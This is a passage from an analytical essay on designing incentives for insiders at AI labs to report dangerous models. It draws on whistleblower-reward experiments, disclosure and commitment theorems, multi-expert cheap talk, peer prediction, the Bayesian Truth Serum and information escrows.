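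That judgement seems fair for fraud, where the harm is money that the government can recover and share, and the lawsuit usually concerns something that already happened. But nothing comparable exists yet for warnings about what a technology might do.

### When money puts people off

An insider who reports out of conscience may dislike being paid for it. Psychologists use the term *motivational crowding* when an outside reward displaces a person's own reasons for acting. If the effect is strong, a reward can reduce the number of reports.

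Butler and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 471 participants. They formed small "firms" in which a manager could break the law, which benefited the firm's two employees and harmed participants who played the public. Each employee decided whether to report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50, and in half the treatments it also earned a $5 reward. The experimenters also varied whether the public knew the manager's conduct harmed them, and whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

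| Does the public know of the harm? | Can the public judge the whistleblower? | Employees who reported without a reward | Employees who reported with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings and did not raise it in the fourth, where the public knew of the harm but could not respond to the whistleblower. Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why. Perhaps people already felt a duty to report harm that its victims could see, and the reward displaced that duty. A confidential tip about a danger that everyone understands resembles this setting, so an AI agency's rewards might not bring in more such tips. But the result comes from a small sample, in which five of 22 employees reported without a reward and five of 24 with one, so I would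 not design a law around it.

A field experiment in Afghanistan found that rewards can reduce reporting. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 education employees in 151 schools to report by phone, in confidence, which colleagues had been absent. He offered some employees money for each absence they reported. He also told some that the ministry might see their reports and punish the absentees, and promised the others that it would not. The reward cut the share who reported an absence from 15% to 10% when punishment was possible, but raised it from 6% to 12% when punishment was ruled out.

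The sum was the same in both groups, so its size cannot explain the difference. People seem to have objected to taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey, 58% of employees approved of unpaid reporting, but 69% had reservations about paid reporting. The reward backfired only in schools where most employees opposed it, and it did not make reports less accurate.

As in those schools, a report at an AI lab could hurt the insider's colleagues, who might be friends and would lose money and perhaps their jobs if the project were halted. But a dangerous model is very different from an absent teacher, and a researcher who fears a disaster may care less about how a payment looks. An agency could find out cheaply by asking lab employees what they think of paid reports, since attitudes predicted the effect in Afghanistan.

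The 30 cases that Beri and Baker collected also suggest that money is rarely a whistleblower's only motive. The one possible exception is Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud as an outsider. Beri and Baker also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act. They stood to gain a share of the recovery, but their three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Such people may still need money to afford to speak, even if it isn't why they speak. Beri and Baker call the experiments on crowding out conflicting, but conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

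### Rewards against equity

If a lab paid a $1 million penalty because of an insider's report, the insider would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 at the SEC's rates. In the cases that Dey and colleagues studied, $140,000 was about three years' salary for an ordinary employee. At a leading AI lab, it would be much less than three years' salary.

Labs do not publish individual employees' shareholdings, so any comparison with an award is rough. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to several of his staff. An award of $300,000 is 0.3% of that. But Altman was describing a rival's offers to a few people, and signing bonuses are not equity, so the figure shows only how large the sums at stake can be.

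The running example shows what an award could buy from someone with less at stake. A halt costs that insider 12, mostly in equity, and the whole truth costs the regulator 7. Suppose the 12 stands for $1 million in shares and the other payoffs scale with it. The whole truth then costs about $583,000, nearly twice the largest possible award of $300,000. The less reliable report, at 2, costs about $167,000, which an award could cover. The largest award could buy the whole truth only from someone with less than about $514,000 at stake. For an insider with $10 million in shares, the price is about $5.8 million, and if the award is 30% of the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $19 million.

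These sums also assume the award is certain. An insider who sees a one in ten chance of receiving $300,000 should value it at $30,000, or less if the case will take years.

Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the penalty, unless penalties are large enough. Their one limit is that the reward must stay below the penalty. Otherwise an insider and a lab could agree to break the law, pay the penalty, collect the larger reward and split the difference.

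Very large rewards may have another drawback. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. Too large a reward for reporting can reduce whistleblowing because it affects what managers tell their staff. A lab could react in the same way by letting fewer people see its test results, which would leave few insiders with information to report.

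Offering insiders a higher percentage of the penalty does not encourage warnings like Jacob Coxon's, which concern a danger that breaks no rule and so brings no penalty.

A reward scheme could even make such warnings rarer. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg's experiment in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* found that some incentive programmes can lead to less reporting than no incentive at all. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes the concern that once people think of reporting as a way to earn money, they may be less likely to report wrongdoing that earns them none. An employee who has read about six-figure awards, and then learns that a worrying test result qualifies for nothing, might conclude that the agency does not want to hear about it.

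A legislature could avoid this by funding fixed payments for warnings, whether or not a penalty followed. That would be closer to Krishna and Morgan's contract, which pays for the report itself. But the agency would then spend public money on judgements it cannot check, and would have to defend paying for some that turned out to be wrong.

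## Does documentary evidence remove the need for commitment?

The reports considered so far have been claims that nobody can check. Some insiders also hold hard evidence, such as an evaluation result or an email. An agency that receives such evidence doesn't have to worry that the insider is lying, but the insider may still have withheld something. Whether a regulator without commitment ever sees the evidence depends largely on which facts an insider can prove.

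### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose each seller knows the quality of his product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and can prove it with a certificate. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects. If he first assumes that a seller who shows no certificate has a product of average quality, he pays 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 show their certificates. The remaining sellers have an average quality of 2, so those with quality 3 show theirs as well. The buyer would then pay 1.5 to a seller who stays silent, so sellers of quality 2 also show their certificates. In the end, the buyer treats silence as a sign of the worst quality.

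Economists call this *unravelling*. In *Evidence Games* (a 2015 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017), Hart, Kremer and Perry trace it to work by Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and others around 1981. The buyer promises nothing. He takes silence as a sign that the product is bad, so sellers of good products have a reason to disclose.

The argument assumes that the buyer knows the seller is informed. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. If some sellers have no certificate, a seller may be silent for that reason, so sellers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it. A hotline for AI employees has an extreme version of this problem because, when nobody calls, the agency can't tell whether someone is hiding a document or no such document exists. It can infer much from silence only if it questions a particular person who would have the document.

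### Provable safety and provable danger

Suppose that in the running example an insider with a safe model can prove that it is safe. They show the proof because it gets them 0, and no response to silence would get them more. A regulator that sees no proof therefore concludes that the model is dangerous and halts it. The regulator learns everything the insider knows and loses only 1.2, without a binding rule or a reward. An insider who knows of a danger ends up with −12 and cannot avoid this, because the regulator now treats a claim of safety without proof the same way as silence.

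Now suppose insiders can prove danger but not safety. If an insider proves danger, the regulator halts the model and the insider's payoff is −12. An insider who stays silent looks the same as one with a safe model, so the regulator still puts the chance of danger at 0.3 and restricts the model, which gives the insider −2. The insider therefore withholds the proof, and the regulator loses 3.2, the same as if the proof did not exist.

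If the regulator bound itself to restrict the model if the insider proved it dangerous and leave it alone otherwise, the insider would disclose the proof and the loss would fall to 1.8. The 0.3 lottery would reduce it to 1.62. These losses are the same as when the insider could prove nothing, because proof of danger only prevents false alarms, and insiders with safe models did not want to raise any.

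| What insiders can prove | Regulator's loss without commitment | Regulator's loss under the best binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 1.62 |
| Danger only | 3.2 | 1.62 |
| Safety, for half of the safe models | 2.5 | 1.62 |
| Safety, for every safe model | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the third row, 35 of every 100 models come with a proof of safety. The other 65 are 30 dangerous models and 35 safe ones whose insiders have no proof. The regulator believes each of the 65 has a 46% chance of being dangerous and restricts them all, which gives a loss of 0.3 × 6 + 0.35 × 2 = 2.5. It would halt models without proof, rather than restrict them, only if insiders could prove the safety of more than 25 of every 28 safe models.

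Requiring documents can even make information more expensive. The payment of 2 for a report of danger was enough only because there were occasional false alarms. If the agency pays only for proof, the false alarms stop, every paid report leads to a halt, and the price goes back up to 7. The total loss here rises from 2.7 to 3.3.

### Which case fits an AI lab?

AI labs mostly fit the case in which insiders can prove only danger, because it is hard to imagine a document that would prove a model safe. A memo about a failed test is good evidence that a model can do something harmful, but a memo about a passed test shows only that the model passed that test, and somebody may later design a better one.

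A regulator can make compliance with safety procedures provable by requiring a signed record of every safety review. A lab that carried out the review can then produce the record, and the regulator can reasonably assume that a lab that doesn't produce one skipped the review. This works better for a company, which the regulator can identify and question, than for an employee, who may not have the record or the right to share it. The records also show only whether the lab ran the required tests, which may be the wrong ones.

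### Theorems in which commitment adds nothing

Several well-known theorems show that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker gains nothing from commitment when the other party has evidence. These theorems seem to contradict the case of provable danger, where commitment reduced the loss from 3.2 to 1.62, so it matters what those conditions are.

The first results concern yes-or-no decisions. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. The speaker knows two relevant facts, and the listener can check only one. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the speaker instead chooses which evidence to show, up to some limit.

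In one of their examples there are five facts, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not. The listener wants to accept if at least three are favourable, but the speaker has time to prove only two. If the listener accepts any two favourable facts, it wrongly accepts in the 10 cases out of 32 in which exactly two are favourable. The listener does better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only if both proven facts come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, and the listener errs in only 4 cases.

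Accepting under this rule still makes sense after the speaker has spoken, because the listener is right in 16 of the 20 cases it accepts. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that whenever the decision is yes-or-no and there are finitely many possible situations, the listener could follow its best binding rule without being bound, as long as the speaker uses the evidence in a suitable way.

They also show that the result can fail with three actions. Suppose the speaker always prefers action A to B and B to C. The right action is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The listener gains 1 from choosing the right action, loses 1 from choosing the wrong one and gets 0 from C. When B is right, the speaker has a document proving it. Otherwise the speaker has no document. The best binding rule is to choose B if the speaker shows the document and C otherwise. The speaker then shows it to avoid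 C, and the listener gains 0.6 on average. Without a binding rule, the listener would infer from a missing document that A is right, and choose A. A speaker who foresees this hides the document, and the listener's expected gain falls to 0.2.

Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, found the condition that separates these cases. Commitment adds nothing if the listener's payoff is a concave function of the speaker's, meaning that as the speaker's payoff rises, each further unit is worth no more to the listener than the one before. The listener's payoff can rise and then fall under this condition. The example above violates it when A is right, because the listener's payoff falls from 0 with C to −1 with B, then rises to 1 with A. The condition always holds when there are only two actions.

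Hart and colleagues consider rewards that can take any value. In their main example, a dean sets a professor's salary and wants it to match the professor's value, while every professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence about their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth 30. Without commitment, the strong professors show their evidence and get 90. The weak ones hide theirs, so the dean cannot distinguish them from those who have none and pays the whole group its average value of 50.

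A binding salary policy cannot improve on this. To get weak professors to reveal themselves, the dean would have to pay them more than professors with no evidence, even though weak professors are worth less. He wants the information so that he can pay them less, which such a policy would prevent.

This result has three main conditions:

- Every professor must want a higher salary, whatever their evidence.
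- The dean's payoff must rise up to one ideal salary and fall beyond it, for every mixture of professors he might face.
- Anyone must be able to reveal all their evidence, and anyone who can pass for a second type must also be able to pass for any type that the second could imitate.

Hart and colleagues also assume that whoever holds the evidence slightly prefers to tell the whole truth. This rules out equilibria in which the dean ignores good evidence because he suspects anyone who offers it.

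Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several people with independent information and relax the first condition. Different types may want opposite things, but if one type is indifferent between two outcomes, all the others must be too. They call this *simple type dependence*. The decision-maker's payoff must also be a weighted sum of the other people's payoffs, plus any direct interest of its own in the action. The weights can depend on those people's types and may be negative.

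### Why the insider's preferences matter

A small change to the professor's case makes commitment valuable again. Suppose that half of all professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, and half have evidence that they are worth 30. The weaker professors now want a salary of 50 rather than the highest one, because more money would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, they hide their evidence and the dean pays everyone 45, which is wrong by 15 each time. Hart and colleagues show that the dean does better by committing to pay 30 to anyone with negative evidence and 70 to anyone without. Both salaries are 20 away from what a weak professor wants, so that professor is willing to reveal the evidence. The dean's only error is then to overpay the stronger professors by 10, which he would not knowingly do without commitment.

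The insider in the running example resembles the weaker professor. An insider who knows of a danger prefers restrictions to no action, while one with a safe model prefers no action to restrictions. Both rank a halt last, so neither ranking is the reverse of the other, and the example lacks even simple type dependence.

Commitment is worth 1.58 when the regulator can leave models alone, restrict them or halt them, but it is worth nothing if any one of these actions is unavailable. If the regulator could only leave models alone or halt them, both types would prefer no action, and it would lose 6.0 with or without commitment. If it could only restrict or halt them, both types would prefer restrictions, and it would lose 3.2 either way. If it could not halt them, it would learn the truth, as before, and lose 1.8.

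Even a shared ranking may not be enough to remove the need for commitment. In an example by Hancart, both types rank three actions in the same order and differ only in how much they like the middle one, yet the decision-maker gains by committing to a lottery. *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment* (Vohra, Espinosa and Ray, 2021) relies on the assumption that the decision-maker's payoff depends only on the agent's payoff and type. The running example satisfies that assumption, so the assumption can't be sufficient on its own.

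Suppose instead that the insider doesn't care about harm. Whatever the truth, this person gets 0 from no action, −2 from restrictions and −12 from a halt. If only danger is provable, the regulator must treat insiders who prove it at least as well as those who stay silent, even though it wants to treat them worse. No rule without a lottery improves on 3.2.

The regulator can still gain by committing to an unusual lottery. It restricts a model after proof of danger and halts one model in six at random after silence. The insider's expected payoff is −2 whether they disclose the proof or stay silent, and the regulator's expected loss is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10/6 = 2.97. The lottery helps because the example narrowly misses Sher's condition. If the regulator lost 12 instead of 10 from halting a safe model, it would gain nothing from the lottery. Commitment is therefore worth at most 0.23 when the insider's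 interests are purely financial, about a seventh of its value when the insider also minds the harm.

An even simpler case is a former employee who has no shares and wants only the largest possible award. The theorem of Hart and colleagues applies to this person, but it does not justify discretionary awards. In their example, a dean wants to pay each professor what they are worth and uses the evidence only to set the salary. A regulator wants the evidence mainly to decide what to do about the model, and once it has the evidence, it would rather pay nothing.

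These theorems apply best to insiders who care only about money. Most potential informants probably care about harm too, as most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers did, and a promise of restraint can make the most difference to such insiders. A regulator should therefore be wary of citing the theorems as a reason not to bind itself.

### When the evidence can be wrong

The theorems assume that evidence is perfectly accurate. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that commitment regains its value when evidence is imperfect, even if informants are purely selfish.

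Another version of the professor's case shows how this can happen. Professors are now worth 90 or 30 with equal probability, and all want the highest salary. The dean receives a reference letter directly, and it is favourable for 80% of the strong professors and 20% of the weak ones. Without commitment, he pays 78 after a favourable letter and 42 after an unfavourable one, the average value of the professors who receive each kind. A weak professor's expected salary is therefore 0.2 × 78 + 0.8 × 42 = 49.2.

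Suppose the dean binds himself to pay a flat 49.2 to any professor who admits to being weak, and to pay everyone else by the letter as before. Weak professors lose nothing by admitting it. Strong professors expect 70.8 from the letter, so they rely on it. The dean no longer pays 78 to weak professors who happen to get a good letter, and his average squared error falls from 576 to about 472.

The arrangement fails if the dean cannot commit to it, because he would want to change the payments in two cases. Once a professor has admitted to being weak, the dean would rather pay 30. And if only strong professors rely on their letters, he knows that an unfavourable letter is a mistake and would rather pay 90. Weak professors who expect either change will not admit to being weak. If the letter were infallible, the dean would pay everyone correctly without asking for admissions.

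The related working paper *Renegotiation proof mechanism design with imperfect type verification* (Silva, 2017) considers a decision-maker who checks reports against an imperfect public signal and cannot promise not to renegotiate. Under the best arrangement, everyone above a certain threshold claims to be the highest type, so the reports do not distinguish among them.

Evidence about AI models is usually imperfect in this way, since a dangerous model can pass a poor evaluation and a safe one can fail it. A regulator might offer each lab a choice between admitting that its model is dangerous and accepting restrictions, or taking an evaluation and facing a halt if the model fails. If a halt is costly enough and the evaluation is reasonably accurate, labs with dangerous models would choose restrictions and labs with safe models would take the evaluation. But since only safe models would then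 be evaluated, every failure would be a false alarm, and a regulator that understood this would waive the halt. Once labs expected the waiver, those with dangerous models would take the evaluation too.

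## Does asking several insiders help?

A second insider who knows the same facts can act as a check on the first, even if neither has a document. Suppose two insiders in the running example both know whether the model is dangerous and report separately. If they disagree, the regulator believes the one who reports danger, so it halts the model unless both call it safe.

Neither insider then gains by being the only liar. If one calls a dangerous model safe while the other reports the danger, the regulator halts the model anyway. An insider who raises a false alarm about a safe model gets −12 instead of 0. The regulator therefore halts only dangerous models and expects to lose 1.2, the same as if it knew the truth itself, without making any promises or payments. Halting after a disagreement is sequentially rational because the regulator then believes the model is dangerous. Truthful insiders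 who both know the facts never disagree, so nothing contradicts this belief.

### Why the insiders may prefer silence

This equilibrium is weaker than it looks. An insider who knows of a danger doesn't gain by lying alone, but doesn't lose by it either:

| What the insider says about a dangerous model | Payoff if the colleague reports the danger | Payoff if the colleague calls the model safe |
|---|---|---|
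| "Dangerous" | −12 | −12 |
| "Safe" | −12 | −5 |

Calling the model safe never leaves an insider worse off and sometimes leaves them better off, so an insider who is even slightly unsure what the colleague will report has a reason to lie. If both lie and the regulator believes them, each gets −5 instead of −12.

A regulator that expects this will stop believing claims of safety. It will ignore both insiders and restrict every model, so insiders who know of a danger get −2 each. This silent equilibrium is always possible, and insiders have good reason to prefer it. Before they know how the model will turn out, each expects to lose 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 in the truthful equilibrium and 2 under silence. The regulator loses 3.2 under silence.

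Two insiders who have the same interests and can coordinate perfectly are in effect one insider, so the regulator can do no better than it could with one: 3.2 without commitment and 1.62 under the best binding rule. The plain promise to restrict after a report of danger still works against such a pair.

Honest mistakes also undermine the check. Suppose that each insider misreads the evidence one time in a hundred, whether the model is dangerous or safe. Truthful insiders then disagree about 2% of the time in either case, so the regulator learns nothing from a disagreement, still puts the chance of danger at 0.3, and restricts the model. An insider who expects a colleague to report the danger can therefore call the model safe and get −2 instead of −12. A disagreement would still lead to a halt only if insiders overlooked dangers more than about nine times as often as they raised false alarms.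 Even then, an insider would gain by lying whenever the colleague had overlooked the danger.

### Experts on a single scale

Economists have studied the same problem with danger measured on a continuous scale, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, notes that a decision-maker who can commit can easily solve it by threatening to do something bad for everyone if the experts disagree. Without commitment, the decision-maker usually won't want to carry out that threat once the experts have disagreed, and will instead choose whatever action seems best given their beliefs at that point.

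If two alarmed insiders each want a response 0.05 more severe than the regulator does, the regulator can believe the lower of their two reports. When the danger is 0.40 and one insider says 0.45 while the other tells the truth, the regulator still responds with 0.40. Understating the danger would move the response further from what the insiders want, so neither gains by lying alone. If the insiders were two employees with equity who wanted a milder response, the regulator would believe the higher report instead. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that a truthful equilibrium of this kind always exists when both experts are biased in the same direction, whatever the size of their biases.

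But two alarmed insiders who meet beforehand can both say 0.45 and get exactly the response they want. They don't need to meet if one hears the other's report first, because the second can repeat the exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) studies experts who speak in turn and finds that they never reveal everything when each speaks only once. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by consulting the second. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate that allows rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

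An agency might therefore pair an alarmed former employee with a current one who holds equity. If they report at the same time, though, full disclosure depends on the regulator holding strange beliefs when the reports disagree. Suppose their biases are 0.05 and −0.05, and they report dangers of 0.45 and 0.40 respectively. To keep both honest, the regulator has to respond with at most 0.35 or at least 0.50, because anything in between would reward one of them for lying. It would therefore have to conclude that the danger lies outside the range of the two reports. Battaglini shows that even with such beliefs, full disclosure is possible only if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale.

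Battaglini then supposes that each expert occasionally observes a random state instead of the true one. Honest experts can now disagree, so the regulator can no longer treat disagreement as impossible and believe whatever is convenient when it occurs. Its beliefs shift gradually with the reports, so an expert can move the regulator's response a little by exaggerating a little. When the state lies on a single scale, such errors, however rare, rule out any equilibrium in which both experts report what they see.

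### Asking people about what they have no stake in

Asking several insiders helps more when the danger has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002, *Econometrica*) shows that several experts can then nearly always reveal everything they know, even if their interests conflict sharply with the decision-maker's.

Suppose a model poses both a cyber risk and a biological risk, and the regulator sets a separate response to each. An engineer on the cyber team wants the cyber response to be 0.1 milder than the regulator does but agrees with the regulator on the biological one. A biologist at the lab wants a milder biological response but agrees with the regulator on the cyber one. The regulator asks the engineer only about the biological risk and the biologist only about the cyber risk. Each can influence only the response on which they agree with the regulator, so both tell the truth. Their answers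 cannot contradict each other because they concern different risks, so the arrangement still works despite occasional errors.

This arrangement also resists some collusion. If the engineer and the biologist both report truthfully, each loses 0.1² = 0.01. If they agree to understate by 0.05, each loses only 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. But if the biologist keeps to that agreement, the engineer loses only 0.0025 by reporting the biological risk correctly. The biologist has the same incentive to break the agreement, so it fails unless something enforces it.

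In general, the two insiders' biases only have to point in different directions that the regulator knows, and each bias need not match one of the two risks. This requirement is a real limit at an AI lab, where the biggest bias usually comes from shares in the whole company. Two shareholders both want milder treatment on both risks, which puts them back in the single-scale case. The insider with no stake in the biological risk may also be the one who knows least about it, whereas the theory assumes that both insiders know everything.

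Ambrus and Takahashi found a further problem when the range of possible responses is limited. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other favours the military, and the policymaker asks each about the other's favourite. If an adviser lies, the two recommended sums can exceed the budget, and the policymaker then needs a response that punishes whichever adviser lied. No such response exists when the advisers' biases are large and point in dissimilar directions. An agency that divides a fixed number of inspectors among several labs could face the same difficulty. Advisers can still convey some information, however large their biases, unless the two want exactly opposite things.

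### When a form needs an extra box

Bester and Strausz's theorem shows that a regulator with only one informant can use a form with one box per type, even if it cannot commit. Their 2000 companion paper shows with an example that this fails once a second person's interests matter, even if that person knows nothing. Evans and Reiche restate the example.

The regulator chooses a number. An informed insider is one of two equally likely types. The regulator wants to choose 0 for one type and 2 for the other, while the insider wants 0.5 or 1.5. An uninformed colleague always wants 1. Everyone's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen number and their own ideal, but the colleague's loss is ten times as large as the others' at the same distance.

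| Messages the insider uses | Number chosen | Regulator's payoff | Insider's payoff | Colleague's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, always true | 0 or 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −10 |
| Three | 0, 1 or 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −5 |
| Two, chosen at random | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

With three messages, one type says "low" or "middle" with equal probability, and the other says "middle" or "high". When the regulator hears "middle", it can't tell which type it faces, so it chooses 1. The regulator therefore learns some of the private information but not all of it, and no equilibrium with two messages is at least as good for everyone. Removing the middle message, as the proof for a single agent does, would raise the regulator's payoff by 0.5 but lower the colleague's by 5.

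Evans and Reiche show that payments agreed before anyone reports can fix this. The regulator and the colleague together get −5.5 with three messages but −1 when the regulator learns nothing. If the colleague pays the regulator 0.5 in advance and the insider answers at random, the regulator and the colleague each end up with −0.5, and nobody is worse off than with three messages. They prove that such payments work whenever only one agent is informed and everyone values money the same way. The payments don't depend on the reports, so they require almost no commitment.

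The repair fails when two agents each have private information. In Evans and Reiche's example, each of two agents is independently one of two equally likely types. With three messages for one agent and two for the other, the payoffs of all three parties add up to 13/8, or 1.625. With two messages each, the total is at most about 1.57. Payments cannot close this gap because they only move money between the parties.

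The extra message helps because one agent's candour depends on the other's vagueness. The second agent will reveal their type only if the regulator sometimes takes certain middling actions, and the regulator takes those only when it is unsure about the first agent. The first agent therefore has to be vague some of the time, and a third message allows the right amount of vagueness. A hotline that makes every employee choose between "dangerous" and "safe" could therefore lose information. The loss in the example is small, though, and an agency could reduce the risk by adding an "unsure" box.

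### Paying insiders whose reports match

Scoring rules compare a forecast with an outcome, but a halted model never produces that outcome. *Peer prediction* doesn't need one because it scores one person's report against another's. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) builds on a 2005 version of this method by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser.

Their example is about a plumber and his customers, but its numbers can also describe an AI model that two engineers test separately. The model is sound with probability 0.8. A test gives a clean result 90% of the time if the model is sound and 15% of the time if it isn't.

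1. Each engineer uses their own result to predict the other's. After a clean result, the chance that the other's was also clean is 87%. After an alarming result, it is only 39%, so the chance that the other's was alarming too is 61%.
2. The regulator pays only if the two reports match. It pays each engineer $1.54 if both say "clean" and $2.62 if both say "alarming".
3. An engineer with a clean result expects 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34 from reporting it and 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34 from lying.
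4. An engineer with an alarming result expects 0.61 × 2.62 = $1.60 from reporting it and 0.39 × 1.54 = $0.60 from lying.

In both cases, an engineer earns $1 more by being honest, provided the other engineer is honest too. Nobody has to find out whether the model was sound. As with any reward, though, the regulator must be committed to paying.

The engineers can earn more by agreeing on an answer in advance. Honest reports earn about $1.40 on average, but two engineers who always say "clean" get $1.54 every time, and two who always say "alarming" get $2.62. The rarer answer has to pay more when it matches, so if most tests are clean, the engineers earn the most by agreeing to say "alarming" whatever the test shows.

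Jurca and Faltings address this by comparing each report with at least three others and paying most when all but one of them agree with it, so people who all give the same answer earn little. This requires at least four reporters, but fewer people may have seen a particular test result. It also assumes that colluders all follow the same simple plan and don't pay one another. No payment scheme can work if everyone can collude and share the proceeds.

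The payments must also outweigh anything else the insider could gain by lying. In the running example, a lie that turned a halt into no action would be worth 7. With the engineers' odds, the payments would have to be seven times as large and would average nearly 10 per report, whereas the direct payment of 7 for a report of danger cost only 2.1 on average. Peer prediction is therefore a poor way to overcome a strong interest in lying. It suits people who care little about what the regulator does and mainly need a reason to make an effort and report honestly.

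### The Bayesian Truth Serum

To set those payments, the regulator must know the odds in advance. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum* (2004) removes this requirement. Each person in a large group answers a question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose many engineers test the model above, and it is unsound, so 85% get an alarming result. Those engineers predict that 61% of all the engineers will say "alarming", while the rest predict 13%. The average prediction (a geometric mean, weighted by the size of each group) is 48.4%. An answer's score is the natural log of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "alarming" scores ln(0.85/0.484) = 0.56. "Clean" is less common than predicted and scores −1.08.

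An engineer with an alarming result thinks the model is fairly likely to be unsound, but isn't certain. Averaged over both possibilities, the engineer's expected score is 0.25 for answering honestly and −0.70 for lying. For an engineer with a clean result, the figures are 0.07 and −0.38. Honesty scores higher because people who have seen something alarming expect it to be more common among others than the rest of the group predicts. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so that people report those honestly too.

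In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes using the serum to set fees for a compulsory government scheme covering AI developers' liability for disasters. Every developer of a sufficiently large model would pay a fee for each training run, based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Respondents might estimate how likely a given disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Insiders worried about trade secrets could then convey the danger implied by what they know without revealing the secrets themselves.

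Developers would want to understate risks to lower their fees. Trout suggests either raising the rewards dramatically or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee. Under the serum, answering honestly is the best strategy only for someone who expects most others to do the same, so he would also ensure the vast majority of respondents were independent experts. He would fine collusion heavily, reward those who exposed it, and forbid participants to poll the experts just before the official survey.

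The serum is good at collecting fragments of knowledge that many people share, but its reliance on outside experts makes it much less suited to a secret that only a few insiders hold. Suppose one engineer knows that a lab skipped a crucial test, and nobody outside knows. She has no reason to expect "high risk" to be surprisingly common among outsiders, so the serum gives her a reason to answer as they do. Trout himself says the serum needs more empirical testing.

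### Holding a report until another arrives

Some insiders fear being the only one to speak more than they fear what the regulator will do. An *information escrow* addresses this by holding a report in confidence and releasing it only when somebody else files a matching one. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in a law journal in 2012, and the US non-profit Callisto has used it for reports of sexual assault.

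Suppose the regulator has committed to restricting a dangerous model, but only if two insiders report it. An insider who reports alone achieves nothing and suffers an extra loss of 6 from being exposed. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only for an insider who thinks a colleague is at least two-thirds likely to report too. An escrow keeps a report secret unless a second insider also files one. An insider who files then gets −5 if nobody else does, the same as from silence, and −2 if somebody does, so filing is never worse than staying silent. If being exposed alongside a colleague also causes a loss, filing still makes sense as long as that loss is below 3.

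An escrow works only if the regulator has made a binding promise to restrict the model rather than halt it. Without that promise, two matching reports would convince the regulator of the danger and it would halt the model, so insiders who foresaw this would file nothing. Insiders must also trust the escrow's operator to keep unmatched reports secret. If only one person knows of the danger, their report would stay in the escrow forever unless the rules allowed its release after a fixed period.

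### Colleagues who won't back a report

Ercole (2026) argues in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* that colleagues decide the outcome of most whistleblowing cases in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Public inquiries have repeatedly found that hospitals dismissed warnings from staff, and the usual response has been to better protect the person who speaks up. Ercole models what happens after someone speaks up, when colleagues choose whether to support the report and management decides whether to accept it.

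A colleague who gives evidence also invites questions about their own conduct. If a whole team cut corners, every witness is a potential suspect, and those who privately believe the report may still keep quiet. In Ercole's model, a colleague supports a report only if the problem seems serious enough, and the cutoff is

(k + φH + Δ × s/(1 − s)) / B.

Here k is the effort of supporting the report, φH is the expected harm from incriminating oneself, Δ is what a colleague gains by staying quiet if management rejects the report, and B is the credit a colleague gets for backing a serious warning that proves right. Management accepts the report only if a share s of colleagues support it.

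For example, let k = 1, φH = 3, Δ = 2, B = 1 and s = 0.5. The cutoff is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If management wants the support of three-quarters of the staff, the last term triples and the cutoff rises to 10. Removing the risk of self-incrimination lowers the cutoff by 3 in either case.

The punishment the whistleblower faces doesn't appear in this formula. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore produce more reports without making management accept any more of them. To remedy this, Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward to support a report. They could then organise openly, since they would have nothing to hide from one another.

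The model is theoretical, and Ercole says its numbers are illustrative because suitable data don't exist. It also assumes that management judges the report, whereas an AI regulator would judge it from outside. But the point about witnesses applies directly to an AI lab. If a team skipped a safety test, most of the people who could confirm it would be those who took part. If an agency protected only the first to speak, the others would have good reasons to deny it.

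### Rewarding the one who breaks ranks

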